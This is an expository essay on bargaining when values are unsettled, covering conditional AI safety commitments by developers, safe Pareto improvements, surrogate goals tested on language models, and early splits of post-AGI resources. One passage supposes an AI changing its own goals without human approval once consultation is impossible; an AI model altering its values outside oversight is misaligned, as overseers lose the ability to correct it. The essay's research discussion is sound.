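AI developers have faced a similar choice over safety precautions. Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a developer that paused alone could fall behind less careful rivals.

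Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
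- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower effort or cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It won't necessarily delay to do so.

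The third commitment comes closest to the test of comparable effort that Ada would need. The second is harder to trigger because a single careless competitor can prevent it from applying. If five competitors each independently had a 90% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only 59% of the time. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and acknowledges in its policy that it will often lack the information to be sure.

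People disagree about how much Anthropic's rewrite of its policy changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) points out that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. A commenter on the post replied that the old policy had been presented as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. The dispute matters for anyone who uses such a promise to influence rivals. If Anthropic's competitors read the old policy as unconditional, they had no reason to think their own precautions would affect whether Anthropic kept its promise.

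OpenAI made its precautions conditional in the opposite direction. In April 2025, it announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

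Under its second and third commitments, Anthropic would be more cautious if its rivals were cautious too. OpenAI's clause lets it loosen its own requirements if a rival is careless. The clause could discourage carelessness in a rival that fears a general loosening of standards, but a rival that wants to move faster loses little if OpenAI loosens its requirements too. Ada's threat to keep her fleet works because Ben would rather she scrapped it. If he didn't care whether she kept it, her promise to match him would give him no reason to scrap his own.

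## Can clashes be made less costly without agreeing on what is fair?

Fairness rules and conditional commitments don't guarantee that Ada's and Ben's demands will be compatible, so it makes sense for them to prepare for a clash. Suppose she has locked in a demand for 50 of the 100 units and he has locked in a demand for 70. A long legal dispute would waste 80 units and leave each of them with 10. If they had agreed beforehand to settle any clash by a short dispute instead, they would waste only 40 units and get 30 each, without either lowering a demand or accepting the other's idea of fairness.

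An agreement like this is a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and a safe one leaves nobody worse off whatever strategies the parties started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) defines it as a change *f* to the parties' programs. If the parties would otherwise have used programs *p*, every party must do at least as well under *f*(*p*) as under *p*, for every possible *p*, and at least one party must do strictly better for some *p*.

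This suits an undecided agent because she only has to know which of two clashes is worse. But it doesn't help Ada if Ben commits first and she gives way. There is then no clash to soften, so she still gets 30 units instead of 50.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann published the first account of surrogate goals in 2017. Oesterheld and Conitzer later gave a more general and formal treatment in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*.

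### Renegotiating after a clash

One way to soften clashes is to use a renegotiation program, which makes its usual demand and proposes something less destructive if bargaining fails. Take DiGiovanni's two agents who demand 50% and 80% of a successor AI's values, the second with a doomsday device. The first agent's renegotiation program works like this:

1. Check whether the other side is also using a renegotiation program. If it isn't, demand 50% and accept the consequences.
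2. If it is, demand 50% anyway.
3. If the demands clash, propose that each side try to take over without using a doomsday device.
4. If the other program makes the same proposal, do that. Otherwise, go ahead with the original clash.

The second agent's program follows the same steps, with a demand for 80% and a threat to use the doomsday device. Neither program lowers its demand after a clash, so neither side can win a larger share by triggering the milder fight.

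Instead of fighting a war over a territory, two countries could hold a lottery for it, weighted by each side's chance of winning the war, or simulate the war and honour the result. Both methods preserve the stronger side's advantage, which gives it a reason to accept them, but the two sides have to agree on their chances or on how to run the simulation.

### Why each side might join

Everyone gains if everyone joins, but each side must decide before it knows what the other will do. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate the problem with two people whose AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first person values slot 1 at 3, the second values slot 2 at 3, and each values every other slot at 1. Failing to meet is worth 0 to both. If each assistant is confident enough that the other will give way, both insist on their own person's favourite slot and the meeting never happens. If both assistants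 are programmed to propose slot 3 after a clash, each person gets 1.

If the first assistant adds this renegotiation step, it will save the meeting when the second assistant's program proposes the same slot and change nothing otherwise. The first assistant therefore can't expect to lose by adding the step, provided it is certain that the other program won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that this reasoning works for every game in their framework, assuming that an agent who expects to do equally well either way will choose to renegotiate.

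The assistants might still propose different improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list several outcomes it would accept, and a fixed rule picks one that appears on both lists. A program can adjust its list to how the other program draws up its own, because listing an outcome might help against one partner but displace a better outcome against another.

They proved that, under similar assumptions about beliefs, each side does at least as well by lengthening its list in a particular way. If both do so, each gets at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, those where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the scheduling problem, this guarantees each person a payoff of at least 1, the same as they would get by conceding completely.

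The first assistant can safely list slot 3 because it is worth only 1 to the second person, the same as slot 1. The second assistant gains nothing by holding out for slot 3 if it could have slot 1. Tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give each person 2 on average, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. An assistant can reasonably turn down the coin toss if it thinks the other will probably accept its own favourite slot.

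The theorem doesn't help in Ada and Ben's original game, because each gets 10 units from a clash and would get nothing by conceding all 100. But if a clash would leave each of them 100 units in debt, the theorem guarantees that neither ends up with less than zero, which they could achieve by both walking away from the resource. The guarantee is most valuable when a clash would be worse for both sides than complete surrender.

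It also requires a lot of transparency. Each side must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to programs it never met, and both must know how much each outcome is worth to everyone. Ada can't meet the second condition while her values are unsettled, unless the two sides bargain only over units and leave aside what the units are for. The proof also assumes that the two sides commit independently. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the central argument doesn't need this assumption, but this still has to be checked more precisely.

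The assumptions about beliefs are more doubtful. Ada has to believe that offering Ben a softer fallback won't make him bargain harder. The argument is that he has nothing to gain by doing so, because she would then withdraw the offer. But Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the published program makes the offer too freely, which leaves Ben with little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni thinks a conditional offer would solve this, but hasn't confirmed it formally.

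Ben might also avoid studying Ada's program closely, in case what he learns weakens his position, and check only whether she uses safe Pareto improvements. If he opts out of them himself, he might then demand more from people who use them. In July 2026, DiGiovanni's team revised its summary of the theorem to soften some strong claims about how plausible these assumptions are.

### Deflecting threats with a surrogate goal

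Renegotiation takes two willing parties, but Ada can adopt a surrogate goal by herself. Suppose Ben again demands 20 of her units and threatens to destroy 40 of them, though he would lose 5 of his own by doing so. Ada gives the AI that bargains for her the extra goal of preventing Ben from burning his own units. He can now threaten to burn 4.9 of his own units instead. If the AI refuses and he carries out this threat, Ada loses nothing.

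Ben will switch only if the new threat works as well as the old one, so the AI must be as likely to give in when he threatens to burn 4.9 units as when he makes an equally credible threat to destroy hers at a loss to himself of 5. DiGiovanni calls this "concession equivalence". Ben has a reason to prefer the harmless threat because he loses slightly less by carrying it out. If the AI gives in 30% of the time and Ben always carries out refused threats, the averages are as follows.

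| Ben's threat | Ben's average gain | Ada's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy 40 of Ada's units | 2.5 | 34 |
| Burn 4.9 of his own units | 2.57 | 6 |

Ada still hands over 20 units as often as before, so the surrogate doesn't make her harder to extort. It only removes the damage from threats that fail. She may have to offer Ben a larger saving if he doubts that her AI cares about the surrogate. For example, if he thinks it would give in to the harmless threat just 29% of the time, he prefers that threat only if it costs him less than about 4.65 units. But too large a saving would encourage him to make threats he otherwise wouldn't.

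Surrogate goals can also make a policy of refusing threats less risky. If 60% of rivals threaten Ada whatever her policy, she loses an average of 24 units per rival by always refusing, compared with 20 by always yielding. If half of the rivals who threaten her switch to the harmless threat because it takes fewer resources, her average loss from refusing falls to 12. Rivals who pay no attention to her policy might ignore the surrogate too, so she can't assume that many of them will switch.

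### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like a real one. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with a normal threat and a surrogate version. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a place in its online directory. The company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant in the normal version, and to burn the same amount of money in the surrogate version. They aimed to make the model give in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the normal one.

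They compared several methods:

- **Prompting:** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** They trained the model further on examples where it responded to surrogate threats as it would to normal ones.
- **Three separate steps:** They asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, they asked for a translation into the normal threat, and then for a response to the translation. They also tried a version with a model specially trained to translate.

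The model answered each of the three questions in a fresh context, so it had no information that the original threat was harmless when it chose whether to give in. With that information, it might refuse more often, since refusing would do the user no harm.

Fine-tuning reproduced the original behaviour most closely. The three-step method was close behind, and simple prompting did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. As one test of side effects, Oesterheld and colleagues used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices in these scenarios by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. Simple prompting changed them by a little over 5 points if the models reasoned aloud first and by more than 10 if they didn't. Simple prompting also lowered some models' scores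 on tests of general ability.

These results are encouraging, but Oesterheld and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far behind current models. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and it refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of its 101 scenarios had three-step results. Some models never gave in to threats at first, and others gave in even to pointless ones, so the researchers needed elaborate prompts to get behaviour worth copying.

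The models also had only two options, giving in or refusing. A real business might respond to a negative advertising campaign by running a positive one, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiment tested only the target's side, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and choose the harmless threat, which is what Ada needs Ben to do.

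### Matching a surrogate to undecided values

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that someone with a surrogate goal doesn't have to assess her bargaining position or judge whether a rival is likely to threaten her. But she does have to know how she would respond to the real threat. This is difficult for Ada if Ben threatens to strip an empty planet and she hasn't decided whether untouched planets matter.

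Suppose she guesses, and instructs her AI to give in to the surrogate threat 30% of the time. If she later decides that empty planets don't matter, she would always refuse the real threat, but her AI would keep losing an average of 6 units to each surrogate threat. If she decides that they matter a great deal, she might give in to the real threat 60% of the time. Assuming Ben would lose 5 units by carrying out the real threat, he would expect to gain 10 units from making it and only 2.57 from the surrogate, so he would go back to threatening the planet.

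A version of the three-step method would avoid the guess. Ada's AI could translate each surrogate threat into the real one and respond according to her current values. She would commit to treating the two threats alike, but not to any particular rate of giving in. The surrogate would then stay calibrated as she changed her mind, provided Ben could verify the procedure.

Ada would still need a provisional response to the real threat, and the AI would need to know which real threat to consider. If Ben doesn't know what Ada cares about, he may not know what he would have threatened. They could agree on a standard translation, for example that burning 4.9 units stands for destroying 40 of hers, but this would cover only threats to things she can count.

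Ada hasn't settled her values, so the surrogate must also be clearly less bad than the real threat on every view she takes seriously. It doesn't have to be something she could never mind. If she concludes that all waste is bad, for example, she will mind Ben burning his own units, but this would matter less if she minded it much less than losing 40 of hers.

### Higher demands when clashes are cheaper

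A safe Pareto improvement helps everyone if they keep their original strategies, but they may choose more aggressive ones if they expect clashes to do less harm. Suppose Ada has committed to demanding 50 units, and Ben, who can't see this, thinks there is a 40% chance that she has. If a clash would leave him with 10 units, committing to demand 70 gets him 46 on average, so he waits and takes 50 instead. If a clash would leave him with 30, committing gets him 54 on average, so he commits. They clash, and each ends up with 30 units instead of 50.

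Ada might therefore join only if Ben demands what he would have demanded if she had stayed out, a condition DiGiovanni calls "participation independence". This protects her from being punished for joining. Together with the assumptions about beliefs, it is enough for the theorem by DiGiovanni and colleagues to hold.

But in the example, Ben passes this test. He locked in 70 before he knew whether Ada would join, so he would have demanded 70 either way. He fails a stricter condition that DiGiovanni also describes, "foreknowledge independence", because he would have settled for 50 if he had known from the start that she wouldn't join. The stricter condition also protects Ben, who gets only 10 units if he demands 70 expecting a soft clash and then meets someone who won't soften it. DiGiovanni considers it an open question which condition agents should insist on.

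Vojta Kovarik's main objection is that people can hardly avoid changing their behaviour once these schemes exist. Kovarik imagines a caravan that promises to treat toy guns like real ones, so that bandits don't need to bring real ones. Against real guns, the caravan's payoff is 3 if it gives in and −2 if it resists. Against toy guns, its payoff is 4 if it gives in and 9 if it resists. Once more than half of the bandits carry toys, the merchant who sends out the caravan does better by telling it to resist everyone. Bandits who foresee this will go back to real guns.

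Nobody has to plan this change. If some caravans happen to be more stubborn, they will prosper while toy guns are common, and other merchants will copy them. One reply is that the caravan should promise to resist only as often as it would if toy guns didn't exist. Kovarik agreed that such a promise would work, but couldn't see how anyone would make it, because a world without toy guns might have developed very differently. The promise may be easier to make for an AI that changes its own goals, since the new goals guide everything it does afterwards.

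Oesterheld has identified a related problem, the "justification gap". A surrogate goal may be better for both sides than their default strategies, but this doesn't explain why they would choose it over some third option. Once Ben has switched to harmless threats, Ada would do better still if her AI refused all of them, because she would lose nothing instead of an average of 6 units. Ben won't switch if he expects this.

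One response is to look for improvements that work from any starting strategy, including the third option, as DiGiovanni and colleagues do with renegotiation. Another is to adopt the surrogate goal before any other bargaining decisions. An AI that already cares about the surrogate has a reason not to provoke threats against it, but Ada has no such reason if she sets the AI's demands first, knowing that the threats will be harmless to her.

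Oesterheld warns that expecting to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years may affect many decisions in the meantime, including how to train the AI. A society that plans to debate its values for a century would therefore do better to adopt a surrogate goal at the start, even though that is when it knows least about its values.

A well-meant safety rule might prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. In an example from DiGiovanni, developers forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then kills all the humans, the AI can no longer get that approval. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult anyone. Renegotiation programs avoid this obstacle because they don't change the AI's goals.

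### Promises that others can check afterwards

Surrogate goals and renegotiation programs are hard to use if the parties can't inspect how each other's representatives make decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied promises that others can check just by watching what happens. In their main example, two countries dispute part of a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim that part by sending its navy or making an announcement.

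Before acting, each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and both reveal what they wrote at the same time. They have already promised to take a particular real action, or to draw one of several by lottery, for each pair of words they might reveal.

| What the countries choose | Payoffs if they act directly | Average payoffs if they use the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2 each | 3.2 each |
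| One chooses navy, the other announcement | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both choose navy | −10 each | −4 each |

Each payoff in the last column is 0.6 times the original plus 2, so the countries face the same strategic problem with better results. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the countries would therefore make the same choices. (Their paper lists −5.5 in the last row, but the formula gives −4, which the countries could get from an even lottery between both really making announcements and both really sending navies.) The countries can gain the extra value if both claim the whole seaway, including each other's waters, and a lottery decides which of them sends its navy. Neither would make such a claim alone, because of the international outrage.

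This method can't help Ada and Ben. Suppose she chooses between demanding 30 and 50 units, and he chooses between 50 and 70. An even split and a 30–70 split both waste nothing, so any safe Pareto improvement must leave both splits unchanged. But if multiplying Ada's payoffs by one number and adding another leaves 30 and 50 unchanged, it leaves all her payoffs unchanged, including the 10 she gets from a clash. The same is true for Ben. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players could improve on a clash if they could all credibly reveal what they would have done by default, but this again requires more transparency.

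In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) later measured how often such methods work. They generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Changing the goals of the players' representatives, as Oesterheld and Conitzer had proposed, could produce a safe Pareto improvement in about 6% of the games. The method with the papers worked in 9%, or in 11% if the players could also promise to destroy some of their own winnings. If they could promise to pay each other, it worked in 46%.

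Payments therefore make a large difference, but in 33% of all the games, they allowed an improvement for only one of the players. The other player would lose nothing by agreeing, but would also have little reason to bother. Payments also made it harder for players to agree on which improvement to use, because they can shift the gains from one player to the other. (Real disputes don't have random payoffs, so these figures are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how often they would work.)

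Payments between Ada and Ben wouldn't help either, for much the same reason as before, but payments to an outsider would. They could sell a contract that pays its holder 80 units if their demands clash. After a clash, they would collect all 100 units, give the holder 80 and keep 10 each, as if they had wasted the rest. A buyer who thinks there is a one in four chance of a clash might pay 20 units for the contract. Ada and Ben would each get 10 of those units whether or not they clashed, so the money wouldn't give either of them a reason to change their demand. Ada could agree to this without knowing what she wants the units for.

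Sauerberg and Oesterheld's scheme requires that the buyer have no influence over the bargaining. Ada and Ben also shouldn't learn the price until the bargaining is over, because they could infer from it how likely the buyer thought a clash was. Nor can they commit to any demands before the sale, since each could raise the price by making a clash more likely. Ada and Ben would therefore have to wait until after the sale to lock in their demands of 50 and 70 units.

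## Can resources be divided or traded before their use is decided?

Ada and Ben would have nothing to fight over if they agreed on shares early and each decided later how to use their own. Ada could then spend a century working out her values without losing units to Ben. But such an agreement is easiest to reach before anyone knows who will be stronger, when Ada also knows least about what she is agreeing to.

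### Agreeing before anyone knows who is stronger

In 2021, Paul Christiano proposed that people keep deliberation separate from competition. He considered pausing competition until everyone had finished thinking. A full pause would have to stop a lot of economic development as well as fighting, since either could give somebody an advantage later. Christiano preferred to let AIs compete on people's behalf. Each person's AI would earn money and keep them safe, and once they knew what they wanted, they would tell it how to use the influence it had gathered.

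Her AI might do badly, though. If Ada and Ben talk at a comfortable pace while their AIs compete at full speed, it may become obvious who has won before they have agreed on anything. Both would have liked to promise each other decent treatment while neither knew the outcome, but the winner no longer has a selfish reason to do so. They could try to agree quickly instead, but Christiano thought this would be hard, and that rushing to a precise agreement might take them far from the kind of deliberation they wanted.

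Christiano suggested getting round this with a quick, minimal agreement. Ada and Ben could promise to avoid all news of the competition until they had reached a better agreement. Or they could promise that, long after the competition was over, they would divide the resources according to a detailed prediction of what they would have agreed to if they had never learned who won. In a stranger version, the winner simulates how the loser would have behaved after winning. If Ada seems to have won, she might be in a simulation that Ben, the real winner, is running to decide how generous to be to her, so she has a reason to be generous.

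These agreements require very little of Ada now, but they need a predictor that both sides trust. The predictor also has to work out how Ada would have bargained, which may depend on values she hadn't formed. Christiano called the ideas "pretty weird" and didn't claim to have solved the problem.

Wei Dai doubted that people would use the protected time well. People may reason as well as they do only because those who reason badly lose out to competitors. If so, a society with a guaranteed share could drift into foolish conclusions and stay there. Wei Dai guessed that poor deliberation would destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that mistakes the wisest people alive could avoid would destroy about 10%, and harder ones another 10%. Neither had much evidence. If Wei Dai is right, a secure share is worth much less to Ada than it seems, though she is unlikely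 to do better without it.

### What an early split is worth

Forethought illustrates the case for agreeing early with an example in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If they agree now to split the resources, each would instead get 5,000.

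Forethought assumes that each power has logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to it. If 1 unit has a utility of 0 and 10 units have a utility of 1, then 10,000 units have a utility of 4. An even chance of getting 10,000 units or 1 unit has an average utility of 2, the same as 100 guaranteed units. Each power should therefore prefer any guaranteed share above 100 units to that gamble, and an even split would give it 5,000.

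Both sides can prefer an even split even when their odds of winning differ. If one side's chance of winning is *p*, its gamble scores 4*p*, while 5,000 units score about 3.7. It prefers the even split as long as *p* is below about 92%, and by the same reasoning its rival prefers the split as long as *p* is above about 8%. Outside that range, a deal that suits both would have to favour the stronger side. For example, a power with a 99% chance of winning would want at least 91% of the resources.

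Waiting makes a deal less valuable. At even odds, the two powers need only 200 units in total to be as well off as they would be without a deal, which leaves 9,800 units of gain to share. Once one side has a 90% chance of winning, the gain is 6,016 units, and at 99% it is only 879. Suppose the odds are even today and everyone knows that next year's news will put one side at 90%. Waiting for the news then loses the two powers 3,784 units of possible gain, whichever side it favors. Forethought proves that the expected gain shrinks like this from any starting odds, provided both sides share the same information. The stronger side may still want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share for signing now and still benefit.

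Logarithmic utility is itself a claim about values, which Ada hasn't settled, and the same gamble looks very different under other assumptions. She might come to care mainly about a comfortable life for a fixed number of people, in which case extra resources will soon stop mattering much. But if she decides that twice as many happy lives are twice as good, extra resources may keep mattering however much she has.

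| How both sides value resources | Guaranteed amount worth as much as the even gamble | One side's chance of winning at which both accept an even split |
|---|---|---|
| By the logarithm | 100 | About 8% to 92% |
| By the square root | About 2,550 | About 30% to 70% |
| In direct proportion | 5,000.5 | None, though at 50% each loses only half a unit |

If Ada has an even chance of winning, she can sign without knowing which row describes her. She loses half a unit from the split if she turns out to value resources in direct proportion, and gains thousands if she doesn't. But if she has an 80% chance of winning, she loses about 3,000 units by signing if her values are proportional, while signing is still an excellent deal if they are logarithmic. An early split therefore suits an undecided agent best when neither side is clearly ahead.

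Agreeing to share the gains can also make a race less dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals who choose when to deploy a very powerful AI that might cause a catastrophe. When the winner takes everything, fear of coming second pushes them to deploy too early. If they will share the gains equally no matter who deploys first, they no longer have that fear and can weigh the benefits against the risk.

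One reader of a summary of Forethought's paper *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) would rather have the two powers build a single AI together and direct it towards "the good". This would leave even more undecided than a split does, but the powers would have to agree on how the AI should work out what is good, which could be harder than agreeing on a number of units. Another reader wanted them to agree not to build superintelligent AI until there was broad consensus on how to do it safely.

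### Trading on what reflection will conclude

Ada can also trade while she is still uncertain about her values. In an example adapted from Forethought, she and Ben each hold 50 units and both think there is a 10% chance that long reflection will support a certain moral view. If it does, Ada will think each unit can do 100 times as much good as it otherwise would. Ben values units equally either way. He promises her all 50 of his units if reflection supports the view, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben now expects 50.4 units instead of 50. Ada's expected value, counting an ordinary unit as 1, rises from 545 to about 1,040.

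Ada can at most double her holdings in the case she cares about, because Ben has only 50 units to sell. She also has to compare what a unit is worth under different moral views, which requires the common scale that philosophers dispute. Finally, Ada and Ben need a way to settle who has won. If the verdict depended on Ada's reflection, she would gain 50 units by reaching one conclusion and lose 6 by reaching the other. Forethought suggests leaving the verdict to a future AI from a developer they both trust, and agreeing in advance on the wording of the question, the date and some tests of fairness.

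### Deciding before being wise enough

Forethought's main worry about all these deals is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough to make them. Ada, for example, might sell her claim to distant resources because she can't imagine needing more than she has, and later think of many uses for them. This would be a mistake if she came to see that her reasons for signing were poor even given what she knew at the time. A deal can also turn out badly through ordinary bad luck, without anyone having made a mistake, as when someone insures a house that never burns down.

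Russia's privatisation in the 1990s shows how this can happen even after an equal division. The government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and had no experience of share markets, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. An early split would likewise do little to protect Ada if she could sell her half right away.

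One safeguard is to cap how much anyone can stake. Forethought suggests, as an illustration, a limit of 10% of a party's eventual claim on future resources. This limits the harm from a foolish deal. A similar cap on a deal between two powers would keep much of the deal's benefit, because most of that benefit comes from making sure the loser isn't left with almost nothing. Suppose they split only 1,000 of the 10,000 units and compete for the other 9,000. The winner ends up with 9,500 and the loser with 500. With logarithmic utility and even odds, this gamble is worth about 2,180 guaranteed units to each side, compared with 100 without a deal. But the powers would still have 9,000 units to race for, so the capped deal would do little to make the race safer.

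Voiding clauses would let the parties cancel a deal that was badly misjudged from the start. Courts already release people from some contracts signed under duress or by mistake, but poor judgement alone is rarely enough. Ada and Ben could agree on broader grounds and let a future AI apply them. Real mistakes are hard to tell from regret about how things turned out. A power that signed when the odds were even and now has a 99% chance of taking everything will have a strong incentive to claim that it misunderstood the terms. The AI would have to consider only what the parties could have known when they signed.

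Forethought also considers requiring people to show that they understand a deal before they can enter it, though people would disagree about how much understanding to require, as they do over euthanasia and organ donation. Early deals could also be allowed to settle who owns resources but not how the owners will use them. This restriction suits Ada particularly well, since she can settle ownership now but not use. Christiano also leaned towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make easier, because he was concerned that people would lock in bad views.

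The parties could instead renegotiate in stages. They might first agree only on the resources they expect to use within 20 years, and promise to discuss the rest towards the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the countries that signed it didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible.

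Staging has a serious weakness when the balance of power is likely to change. If one side has a 99% chance of taking everything by the time of the review, the other can hope for at most about 880 of the 10,000 units, although it could have had 5,000 at the start. Both sides also have a reason to race for a stronger position as the review approaches. Staging gives Ada more time to think about the later resources, but she loses much of her protection against Ben. Even a permanent deal protects her only if the eventual winner keeps it.

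### Pricing particular things

Even if a deal gives Ada half of everything, she still has to decide when to trade part of her half for something else. Suppose she owns ten star systems and Ben offers her 20 units for any one of them. She thinks each has an 80% chance of being worth 5 units to her once she has settled her values, and a 20% chance of being worth 50. That averages 14 units, so the offer looks generous.

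But Ben chooses the system. If he can predict Ada's conclusions better than she can, he can pick one that will be worth 50 to her and sell it back when she realises this. If the chances are independent, at least one of the ten systems will be worth 50 to her about 89% of the time. Ada's average was correct for a system picked at random, but it is far too low for the one Ben would pick.

She also gives up some benefits by trading too soon. In an example from *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and at first see no option better than cutting it in half. They then think about what they want it for and realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have all of the part that matters to them. The paper proves that two bargainers in matching positions who use Nash's formula should both expect to gain by clarifying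 their values first, as long as they might turn out to care about different parts. The gain is largest when their preferences are most opposed.

The proof assumes that clarifying values takes almost no effort and that neither side hides what it expects. It also doesn't cover the case where one side commits to a demand while the other is still thinking. Dividing ownership early would help with that case. If the arborist and the baker each take half of the seeds and half of the rind now, they can still swap later and reach the same result. If they trade before clarifying their values, however, the arborist might give away the seeds.

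### When the other side picks the proposal

Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, study what happens when one side chooses the proposal and the other may be unable to judge it. A proposer privately sees a set of workable options, knows what each would give both sides, and proposes one. The responder accepts it or keeps things as they are, which is worth 0 to each. With some probability she can see what the proposal is worth. Otherwise she knows only that he chose it, and he can't tell whether she can see its worth. The options are good for her on average, so she would accept one drawn at random.

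In the main example, an option worth *x* to the proposer is worth 2 − *x* to the responder. The values of *x* vary randomly around an average of 1, and about 86% of options benefit both sides. If the responder can never judge a proposal, the proposer picks his favourite. With three options, his favourite is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, to him on average. That leaves her about 0.17, so she accepts. A fourth option raises his average to about 2.08, so she does better to refuse whatever he proposes.

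Now suppose she can judge the proposal a quarter of the time and he has eight options. He proposes something good for both 84% of the time, and chooses a harmful option over a mutually beneficial one only when it is worth about three times as much to him. Even so, she accepts only about 17% of the proposals she can't judge, and they reach agreement 34% of the time. If she accepted more of the proposals she can't judge, he would propose harmful options more often. If she refused them all, he would have no reason to propose anything harmful, so she would do better to accept.

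More options make this worse. As their number grows, the proposer almost always suggests something good for both sides, but the rate of agreement in the example falls towards 25%, because the responder hardly ever accepts a proposal she can't judge. To generalise this result, Ali and colleagues assume that the proposer's favourite options harm the responder, and that the mutually beneficial options he likes best leave her with very little.

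This distrust also hurts the proposer. With eight options, he expects 0.58 and she expects 0.10. If he could bind himself to propose an option that benefits both of them whenever one exists, he would expect 1.47 and she would expect 0.53. If he let chance pick the option, he would expect 0.90 and she would expect 1.03. Offering a menu of options can also help if the menu is broad enough. When there are very many options in this example, the menu must include at least 37% of them before a responder who can't judge any of them will pick one blindly. A shorter menu can be worse than a single proposal, because the proposer can include one good option for a responder who can judge, then fill the rest with his favourites.

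### Ignorance of values and ignorance of facts

The model specifies only what each option is worth to the responder, so her ignorance could be about either facts or values. If Ben can predict what Ada will come to value, she is in much the same position as the responder, but worse off in one respect. The proposer holds back partly because the responder may be able to judge what he proposes. If a trade depends on values Ada hasn't settled, Ben knows that she can't judge it. In the example, she would then refuse every proposal once Ben had four or more options.

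The comparison is weaker if Ben can't predict Ada's values either. He then doesn't know which trades would harm her, so he picks the one he likes best. That is bad for Ada only if trades that suit him tend to hurt her. If his gains are unrelated to hers, his favourite is as good for her on average as a trade picked at random.

Another difference is that an expert can't tell Ada what she should value. Ali and colleagues found that both sides can gain when the responder becomes better able to judge proposals. A surveyor can tell Ada which metals a planet contains, but not whether she should care about leaving it untouched. Random selection and broad menus are more useful to her because she can ask for them before settling that question. She still has to believe that a typical trade with Ben would be good for her, and some of the values she is considering might make that doubtful.

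Not knowing exactly what something is worth to you can be an advantage. *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing* (Roesler and Szentes, 2017) considers a buyer whose value for an object is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A seller, to whom the object is worth nothing, names a single price. If the buyer knows nothing more about her value, the seller charges 0.5 and she gains nothing on average. If she knows her value exactly, he still charges 0.5, and she buys half the time and gains 0.125 on average. But with the partial knowledge that is best for her, the price falls to about 0.2. She then always buys and gains about 0.3 on average, although she sometimes pays more than the object is worth to her.

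The price falls because the seller knows how much the buyer might have learned, and her possible estimates are spread out so that he would gain nothing by charging more. He may therefore raise the price if he thinks high estimates are even slightly more likely than she does, as *Disagreeing About What the Buyer Might Learn* (2026) shows. So Ada could benefit from half-formed values only if Ben knew very accurately how far her reflection had got. She would find it hard to tell him, since she doesn't know how much she has left to work out.

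## Can a rule stay open to correction without becoming exploitable?

If Ada fixes a rule before she has thought much about bargaining, it may turn out to be foolish. But if she can revise it, Ben has a reason to try to get her to revise it in his favour. Suppose she has committed to demanding 50 of the 100 units, but would lower her demand if she heard a good enough argument or met a strange enough opponent. Ben will then look for such an argument or pretend to be such an opponent.

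*The Commitment Races problem* gives a small example of the danger of fixing a rule too early. Kokotajlo learned about a way of making decisions called updatelessness and resolved to follow it from then on, but a few years later was glad that the resolution hadn't been binding.

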